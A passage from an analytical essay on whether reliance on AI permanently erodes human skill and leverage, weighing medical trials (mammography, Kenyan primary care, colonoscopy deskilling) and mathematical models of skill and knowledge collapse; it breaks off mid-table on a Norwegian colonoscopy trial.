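Those who fear permanent loss reply that in all these examples of resistance, employers and rulers still depended on people. Striking gave the screenwriters leverage because studios needed scripts. If people lose this kind of leverage as AI replaces their work, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, past resistance is a poor guide to the future.

Narayanan shares some of this fear. He says a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be "already dystopian", even if those systems behaved exactly as their makers intended. But he disagrees that it is inevitable, and thinks people can prevent it through policy and politics if they start now. So the disagreement is largely about timing and whether people will act while institutions still need them.

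There are signs so far that societies adapt and reverse course. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them, according to Prospect magazine. A hospital that needs its radiologists has to listen to them. But the figure doesn't show whether those radiologists could still read a scan without AI.

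People need skill as well as leverage to oppose a use of AI. A doctor who can't tell that a program is wrong has no reason to object to it, even if the doctor's job is secure. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral" in his own work, in which using AI for a task he hasn't yet mastered makes him lose what little skill he had. His remedy is to learn the task first, and he spends about ten hours a week on new methods and topics. As a professor, he can arrange his week that way, but a junior doctor on a busy ward probably can't unless the hospital sets aside the time.

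### What this view predicts

If societies do adapt and reverse course, the following should happen over the coming years.

- In work where mistakes are costly, reliance on AI grows slowly, even if the number of users grows fast. Narayanan and Kapoor name the adoption rate as a key figure to watch, since very fast adoption could leave regulators too late to intervene.
- Organizations that automate too much bring people back. Narayanan says that many companies that rushed to automate are already discovering the limits, the costs and the legal liabilities.
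- Professionals spend more of their time directing and checking AI, and can still catch its mistakes.
- Opposition grows as the harm grows, and wins limits that last, such as laws or terms in employment contracts. Protests that change nothing would fit the gradual disempowerment account just as well.
- Countries diverge, and some of those that restrict AI keep their restrictions despite the competition.
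- Some people give up AI by choice, and their skills or relationships recover when they do.
- Repairs come before removing the AI has become too expensive for anyone to attempt.

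## The view that holding AI back also does lasting harm

Suppose the hospital with the chest-scan software had decided not to buy it so that its doctors would keep their skill. The doctors do keep their skill, but one misses a tumor that the software would have flagged, and the patient dies. The hospital can still buy the software next year, but her death is irreversible in the strict sense, which a loss of skill seldom is.

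People who hold this view argue that what AI provides is often worth more than what it displaces, and that warnings about permanent damage tend to overlook the people harmed by delay. Medicine is the field with the most evidence. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) makes the medical case for AI and complains that doctors tend to play down their own errors. He does not argue that doctors should give up their independence, so his essay better supports the claim that the gains are large than the claim that they are worth that loss.

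### How much harm wrong diagnoses do

Topol relies on an estimate that about 795,000 people in the United States die or become permanently disabled each year because of a missed or delayed diagnosis. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues published it in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023). They started with 15 diseases that are dangerous to miss, such as stroke, sepsis and lung cancer. For each disease, they multiplied the number of new cases a year by the share of patients who suffer serious harm after a diagnostic error, which they worked out from earlier studies. They did the same for other infections, cancers and diseases of the blood vessels, using average rates. Then they scaled up the total, because these three groups account for only about three quarters of serious harm from misdiagnosis. The result was 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities, with a plausible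 range for the total of 598,000 to just over a million.

The weakest part of the calculation is the share of errors that lead to serious harm. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, point out that it comes from only five studies, which recorded 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of the five were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors probably remember the worst ones. It is also hard to know whether a patient would have died anyway. The three researchers prefer a more conservative estimate of 549,000, which counts only the main diagnosis in each hospital record. They would also say that errors contributed to the harm rather than caused it.

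*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* is a smaller study that counted errors more directly. Researchers reviewed the records of 347 hospital patients and found diagnostic errors in 52 (15%), with major harm in five.

Even half a million people a year is a huge number, but AI could not save all of them. Newman-Toker and colleagues say it is uncertain how much of the harm is preventable. Their estimate also leaves out the harm from treating diseases patients don't have, which software could increase if it raised too many false alarms. And the best evidence for AI comes from cancer screening, but cancers account for only about 13% of the serious harm in their estimate, against 34% for infections and 29% for strokes, heart attacks and similar events.

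### The Swedish mammography trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual practice in Europe. With AI, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those in the highest category, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the image themselves. Radiologists always made the final decision.

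*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
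| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers while doing 44% less reading, and false alarms hardly rose. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

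Gommers and colleagues set out to show that screening with AI was not substantially worse as measured by interval cancers, and they did. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction in these cancers, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so there may have been no reduction.

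The difference in interval cancers was about 11 cases, far fewer than the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found at screening. Many of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused any trouble. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she doesn't need. Hernström and colleagues took some reassurance from seeing no increase in the lowest-risk form of early cancer inside the milk ducts. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also tested only one program in one country, mostly with experienced radiologists.

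### From written cases to real patients

Diagnosing an illness is a broader task than reading a mammogram because the doctor must choose among many possible explanations, and early evidence on whether AI helps with this was discouraging. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, and some doctors had access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used the model gave those with it a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

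This result is uncomfortable for people who want to preserve doctors' independent judgment, because the doctors had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did and gained almost nothing from it. They may have stuck to their first impressions or asked the model poor questions, but nobody tested either explanation. The study also used only six written cases, so the result may not hold in a clinic.

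Newer randomized trials of open-ended diagnosis have had better results than this one, which Sánchez, writing in October 2026, treats as the only one. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another used AMIE, an experimental Google system. Specialists who did not know which assessments were aided found significant errors in 24.3% of the unaided ones and 13.1% of the aided ones. In a separate trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), medical students benefited too.

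The cardiologists worked from past records, so the trial could not show whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. About half of the officers had software that commented on each case as they wrote it up.

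Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. However, experts judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often in the AI group. Topol cites an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits in Nairobi in which a similar tool reduced errors. He calls that study a randomized trial, while Agweyu and colleagues call it a quality-improvement study.

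The Kenyan trial also gives some idea of what can be lost when clinicians are free to disregard AI advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious kind of alert and rated about 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

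Neither trial tested the models available now. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Kenyan trial stopped enrolling patients in July 2025. Better models may produce larger gains, but more accurate advice helps a patient only if someone acts on it.

### Why a doctor's independence is worth protecting

Krook assumes that nothing could compensate people for losing their autonomy, by which he means control over their own lives. A doctor's professional autonomy is different because it includes authority over decisions about somebody else's body. Doctors may enjoy exercising that authority, but their enjoyment doesn't give patients enough reason to accept it.

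One reason is that a doctor who is free to depart from a rule can give better care when the rule doesn't fit the patient. This reason gets weaker as software improves. If a program reliably made better decisions than doctors, including in unusual cases, their freedom to ignore it would mostly harm patients.

Another reason is that an independent doctor can act as a check on employers and governments. A factory's doctor can refuse to send an injured worker back too early, and a prison doctor can refuse to certify that a prisoner is fit for punishment. A doctor who is willing and able to put the patient first can do this without being more accurate than a machine.

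However, professions have also used their independence to protect themselves. In the late 1930s, a cooperative in Washington, D.C. began paying doctors a salary to treat its members, who paid a fixed monthly fee. The American Medical Association and the local medical society punished doctors who worked for it and pressed hospitals to shut them out. Organized medicine opposed such practices as a threat to doctors' independence, but they also threatened doctors' incomes. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld both societies' convictions for restraining trade. A doctor who objects to AI today may be protecting patients, their own livelihood, or both, and patients can't easily tell which.

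Defenders of professional autonomy can accept all this and still argue that independent judgment matters most when the software fails, or when it serves someone other than the patient. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) expect insurers and other organizations that manage the cost of care to use AI to help decide who gets which treatment, and for how long. A program built for this purpose could predict costs very accurately and still recommend the wrong care for a patient.

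This can happen without bad intentions. Sánchez describes a commercial program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. It predicted costs well, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem.

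There is also evidence that doctors catch AI's ordinary mistakes. In the Swedish trial, the software put 7.2% of mammograms in the highest risk category, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women for more tests. Without their judgment, many more healthy women would have had false alarms. In the cardiology trial, AMIE reported a heart abnormality that did not appear in the patient's records, and withdrew the claim after a cardiologist questioned it.

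But a doctor's judgment is not always enough. The sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone tested it independently, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to notice. So hospitals need to audit their software as well as employ doctors who can disagree with it.

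Some of AI's benefits in medicine may depend on doctors' independence. Topol hopes that software will take over note-taking and give doctors more time with each patient. Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that patients will get this time, because a hospital could have doctors see more patients instead. Topol sees the same danger and calls on doctors to stand up to administrators together, which they can do only if they still have some bargaining power.

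### People who have no doctor, or no company

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. For many patients there, the alternative to AI is a clinical officer with no one to consult, or no care at all. The software in the Kenyan trial cost about four cents per patient to run. Rules that protect the judgment of doctors in Stockholm could do harm in places with no doctor if they kept such software out.

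A similar argument applies to companion chatbots. A man who tells a chatbot about his bad day instead of ringing his sister may be giving something up. But someone who has outlived their friends and family may have nobody to ring, so the chatbot replaces an evening of silence. That doesn't show that the chatbot helps, and it could make that person or the neighbors less likely to seek each other out. A health ministry could likewise come to treat cheap software as a reason not to train doctors.

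### Whether the gains require giving anything up

Anyone who argues that AI's benefits justify the losses has to show that those benefits are large for the people AI is supposed to help. Trials so far show more cancers detected and fewer recorded errors, but neither the Swedish nor the Kenyan trial showed that fewer patients died. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial in primary care could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't rule out a benefit, but it makes the harm from delaying AI hard to calculate.

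They also have to show that people can't get these benefits while keeping the human ability. In the Swedish trial, the 44% saving came from having radiologists read fewer mammograms, so it necessarily meant less practice. (Sánchez cites early evidence from colonoscopy that doctors' unaided skill may decline after AI arrives.) The trial's other main gain, better detection, may not require less practice. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two radiologists still read every image and had AI as well. On mammograms, the radiologists found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in an earlier group without AI, though they also recalled slightly more women. A health service with enough radiologists could choose this arrangement and give up the saving, but many countries don't have enough.

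The case for giving up human judgment would be stronger where a doctor's involvement makes the result worse, as it seemed to in the GPT-4 trial. If that also proved true of real patients, requiring doctors to make the final decision would lead to more deaths. Even then, a hospital could let the software decide and have its doctors practice regularly without it, so that they could take over when it fails. The case would then depend on whether the time and money spent on this practice would do more good if spent on other patients.

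## Whether dependence on AI has a point of no return

A hospital that has its doctors practice without AI needs to know how much practice is enough, and whether skill can fall so far that practice no longer restores it. Kulveit and colleagues did not say where that point would be. Park, Kim and Han (2026), three researchers in a South Korean electrical engineering department, tried to calculate it in *The enrichment paradox*. They conclude that once AI is about 85% as capable as human experts, people's own ability collapses and is practically impossible to recover.

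### Two equations for skill and delegation

The model follows two quantities. Human capability, H, runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full skill). Delegation, D, is the share of tasks that people hand to AI, also from 0 to 1. The first equation gives the rate at which capability changes over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, allows people to relearn a skill from nothing through schools or training. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, so learning is multiplied by 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The last term is the skill they lose through disuse, which grows with delegation.

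The second equation gives the rate at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H, and D̄ is the average level of delegation in the population. The number γ measures how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI's ability and their own, and δ measures the social pressure to do what others do. So people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate more.

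As long as the AI falls short of human experts (K < 1), the model has two stable states. People either have full skill and delegate nothing, or have no skill and delegate everything. A population drifts toward one state or the other depending on which side of a dividing line it is on. If the AI fully matches human experts (K = 1), the state of full skill stops being stable.

Park and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 people at 50 levels of AI capability (K). When K was below 0.80, average human capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which more food for a prey species can destabilize both the prey and its predators.

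### Where the threshold comes from

On their own, the two equations keep the state of full skill stable up to K = 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold of 0.85 to random variation, which pushes some simulated people across the dividing line early.

The outcome also depends on the starting point. In the second equation, delegation falls only when H is greater than K + (δ/γ)D̄. The simulations set δ and γ equal, so people take tasks back only if their capability exceeds the AI's capability plus the average level of delegation. The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. At K = 0.90, starting to take tasks back would have required a capability above 1, which is impossible, so their delegation could only rise.

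A group that began with a capability of 0.95 and delegated 2% of its tasks would need a capability of only 0.92 at the same K. It would take tasks back from the start and keep its skill. In this model, a highly skilled profession that has barely begun to use AI can keep its skill while using software that would cause a less skilled profession to lose its own, so no single level of AI capability is dangerous for everybody.

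### Whether lost skill comes back

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it, but their first equation does not support this.

Suppose people have lost the skill entirely and someone then removes the AI, so that H = 0 and D = 0. The equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). Its solution gives the time to get back to half of full capability:

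t = [ln((0.5 + ε)/0.5) + ln(1/ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε = 0.01, recovery takes about 4.6/α. Park and colleagues instead give the timescale of recovery as 1/(αε), or 100/α, which is more than 20 times as long. Their figure uses the speed of learning at the start, when people know nothing. But learning speeds up as they regain skill, and it is about ten times as fast by the time capability reaches 0.1.

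The simulations use α = 0.05 and β = 0.03. At those rates, people who delegate everything fall from full capability to 1% of it in about 154 units of time. If that fall took a decade, they would need about five years without AI to recover to half of full capability, and about eight years to reach 90%. The paper's supplement gives roughly 2,000 units of time for recovery to half, but the main text gives 77.8, almost exactly the equation's result for a recovery from 1% to half.

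If ε fell to a hundredth of its value, perhaps because few teachers were left, recovery would take only twice as long. If ε were zero, a population that had completely lost the skill could never relearn it. But in this equation skill declines in proportion to what remains, so it never quite reaches zero.

A real profession might not recover so quickly, because the learning term is an assumption too. But in this model, the loss does not persist once the AI is gone. While the AI remains, the loss lasts because people have no reason to take tasks back, which is a failure of removability. When everybody delegates everything, D̄ is 1, and a person would need a capability above K + 1 to start working unaided. Nobody can reach that, even if the AI has become useless and K has fallen to zero. The equations leave out the fact that real people abandon tools that stop working, and that a hospital or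 a regulator can order them to.

### One day a week without AI

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule requiring people to do some tasks without AI. At K = 0.90, applying the rule to 20% of tasks, or one working day in five, left people with 92% more capability than they had without the rule.

Capability rose from 0.159 to 0.305, so people still lost more than two thirds of full skill. A 10% practice requirement raised it to 0.218, and it did not pass one half until the requirement reached 40%, which raised it to 0.528. The comparison group also got some practice, because its AI failed at random 5% of the time. In a related simulation, AI that failed a quarter of the time left people with 2.7 times as much capability as AI that never failed.

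Regular practice could still be a good rule. The American aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly by hand when their workload is low. But the 92% figure depends on the rates chosen for learning and forgetting, and on the assumption that people learn as much from an hour of required practice as from an hour of ordinary work. A hospital that wanted to know whether one day in five was enough would have to test its own doctors.

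### What the model has been fitted to

Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in four fields, using one figure from each.

| Field | Decline they used | Period |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks |
| Finding one's way without GPS | 30% | 36 months |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months |

A curve with one adjustable number can pass through any single point, so the close fit in each field is not evidence for the model, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They also estimated forgetting from a simplified equation that omits learning and holds delegation constant, so these fits cannot test for a tipping point.

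Some of the model's figures do not measure what they are meant to represent. The 38% for flying is the share of pilots who failed a task in a simulator, not the share of their skill that pilots lost. The 30% for GPS comes from a correlation between GPS use and worse spatial memory. The colonoscopy figure comes from an observational study of Polish doctors.

The main test of the model uses the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, from 2003 to 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for 95% of the variation in 102 scores. But the test uses internet adoption as the measure of delegation, and adoption doesn't show what teenagers use the internet for. The test also takes adoption as an input instead of having the model predict it, so it bypasses the second equation, which the model needs for its two stable states. The scores end in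 the year ChatGPT came out, and the average fell by only 5.6%. A slow decline of that size isn't enough to tell whether a collapse would follow.

Park and colleagues compared AI models with human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. They divided each model's score on each test by the experts' score, then averaged the four results. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, though a lower estimate of its bar exam score would put it at 0.83. GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. By this measure, professionals have worked for years with AI that is past the threshold.

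But an exam score is weak evidence of how much of a job people will hand over to AI. The Kenyan clinical officers, for example, seldom followed their software's advice in full, though most of it was sound. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis" and say that current evidence supports their rates of decay but not the threshold.

### Students and volunteers who lost their AI

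The school figure comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports one of the best experiments on the subject. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part. After a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced with their textbooks and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld answers. Then they all took an exam without help.

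During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with books, while the tutor group scored about the same as the group with books. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most students with the ordinary chatbot just asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. They also believed they had learned as much as everyone else. People who misjudge their learning this way have little reason to change how they use the AI.

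This is evidence of never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task while someone was learning, rather than of forgetting. The calibration assumes that the 17% built up over four sessions, but it did not, because each session covered a different topic and was followed by its own test, according to The Hechinger Report. Park and colleagues also cite the tutor group as students who "recovered fully", but those students had no measured loss to recover from. Nobody retested the others later to see whether they caught up.

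In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some participants could use GPT-5 while they worked through problems. They then lost access without warning, and everyone had to answer three more problems alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

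| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. In the second experiment they checked everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

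In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints, although the two groups had started out about equally good. People chose how to use the AI, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the gap. Still, the pattern fits the results for the tutoring chatbot in Turkey.

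Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and they turn to AI more readily the next time. If so, using AI would make people less willing to give it up, in a loop like the one in the equations. But the experiment took only about 15 minutes, and pay did not depend on correct answers. People may try harder when their grades or their patients depend on it. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

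### Lock-in through other people's choices

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes how people can become locked into dependence on AI without first losing any skill. People choose between checking AI output and accepting it without checking. Everyone is better off if everyone checks, but each person gains by leaving the checking to others. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

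Hila writes the benefit of delegating as P/C + rn, where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is what each person gains when one more person delegates. As more people delegate, errors spread, fewer people can spot them, and P eventually falls. But delegating keeps getting more attractive as long as r exceeds the drop in P/C that each new user causes. A careful accountant may then stop checking results because clients now expect the speed of accountants who don't check.

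This lock-in depends on r staying large while quality declines, and Hila offers no data on either. It may also be temporary, because the arrangement can become unstable if errors become so common that buyers can't tell good work from bad. Hila describes two other possible outcomes. In one, a stubborn minority continues to check. In the other, institutions reward checking and punish failure to check. Hila's account therefore leaves a way out through professional rules, which the equations of Park and colleagues do not include.

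### A shared stock of knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, make the most carefully worked-out case for a point of no return. In their model, a person who makes the effort to learn gains knowledge for their own decision, such as a diagnosis of one patient, and also adds a little to what everyone knows. When AI supplies the knowledge for individual decisions, people make less effort to learn, so shared knowledge shrinks even while those decisions improve.

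The stock of shared knowledge, X, changes from one generation to the next as follows:

next X = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)]

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much shared knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. Effort rises with X, because someone with no grasp of medicine gains little from studying one patient. Effort falls as AI advice becomes more accurate.

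Whether this produces a trap depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. The elasticity of effort is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1%. When knowledge, X, is close to zero, the effort needed to keep it from shrinking is proportional to X², while the effort people actually make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so as X shrinks, actual effort falls faster than the effort needed, and knowledge declines to zero.

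Below 4, more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge, but knowledge would recover from any level above zero if the AI were removed. Above 4, it would recover only if enough were left. Once the stock falls below a certain point, people have too little to build on, and it keeps shrinking even without AI. In the equations of Park and colleagues, by contrast, the loss does not persist after the AI is removed.

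Acemoglu and colleagues consider a temporary ban on AI advice to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, calls this two-phase policy necessary in its summary, but the paper omits the ban if the stock of knowledge is high enough to begin with.

Nobody knows whether the elasticity is above or below 4. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes this one of its main objections, and cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline is a real effect of the kind Acemoglu and colleagues describe, but estimating the elasticity also requires knowing how much the reward for contributing fell, which a count of posts doesn't measure.

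The model also assumes that nobody produces shared knowledge on purpose. Real societies pay scientists and teachers to do so, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory years of medical training make effort less elastic. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so no older people pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the model's stability results.

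The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but AI already does so in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this, knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it can still settle at a low level. The danger is therefore greater for questions whose answers take a long time to check, such as which treatment helps patients over ten years.

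### How to tell a threshold from a gradual decline

Researchers could start by measuring each year how well staff work without AI, in many workplaces whose AI differs in quality. If decline is gradual, skill should be somewhat lower wherever the AI is somewhat better. If there is a threshold, most workplaces should either keep their skill or lose nearly all of it, with few in between. An average can't distinguish these patterns, because it would be the same whether half the staff lost all their skill or all of them lost half.

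Studies would also need to follow people after the AI is gone. The experiments in Turkey and the United States tested people once, right after the AI was taken away. A second test some months later, with practice in between, would show whether those who had used AI caught up with the rest.

To test for the lock-in that Park and colleagues describe, researchers would have to give different groups breaks from AI of different lengths and then let them choose whether to go back. A simple ban would not be enough, because under their first equation people recover whenever they are kept away from AI. If there is a tipping point, people whose break was long enough would continue to do much of the work themselves, while the others would return to AI and lose the skill again. To test for the trap that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, researchers could randomly vary the accuracy of AI advice and record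 how much people still try to learn, which would help them estimate the elasticity.

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Software outages are disturbances that happen anyway, so a hospital could record how long its doctors take to return to their usual accuracy and speed after each one. If that time grew from year to year, dependence on AI might be nearing a tipping point, though a busier ward or less experienced staff could produce the same trend.

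## Whether doctors lose skill through AI, and whether it returns

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. AI software can mark possible polyps on the video, while the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. Clinics can easily switch this software off, so colonoscopy has become the main test of whether AI erodes doctors' skill.

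### A fall in detection in Poland

Four Polish clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, as part of a trial that used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

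In 1,443 examinations without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If lost skill explains all of it, then in about one patient in 17, the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. Around the time the clinics got it, Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program, on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. But the extra patients partly replaced screening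 appointments, which the study did not count, so the doctors may not have been much busier.

A change in the patients seems to me the more serious problem.

People who had been on a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. The results with AI also point to a change in the patients. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would have fallen both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

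Most of the drop also came from a few doctors. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The women may have had more skill to lose. Or they may have had an unusually good three months before the software arrived, in which case their rate would have fallen anyway.

Critics have also objected that other measures did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls difficult to square with a genuine loss of skill. This is only partly right. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, in about the same proportion as the detection rate, but the numbers varied too much to rule out chance. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, because doctors found as many of these per examination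 as before, though only about 90 in total.

### Lost skill or a change of habit

Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. About 10 minutes with a chatbot is hardly long enough to forget how fractions work, but people in experiments by Liu and colleagues solved fewer fraction problems afterwards.

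A missed adenoma is as bad for the patient whether the doctor was inattentive or had lost skill, but the cause affects whether the loss lasts. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully might start again as soon as the software is gone, or after a warning from a colleague, whereas one who can no longer recognize a flat polyp needs training. Park and colleagues assume that skill declined, and their threshold model treats the Polish result as 12 weeks of forgetting.

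One way to tell the difference would be to record how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera. Shorter times would suggest a change of habit. Zhou points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the Polish study has no data on this.

Nor could the study show whether the loss persists, because the doctors were still using AI on other days.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

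*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether any loss of skill persists. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They did 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori, a doctor at the University of Oslo, worked on this trial and the Polish study.

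The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
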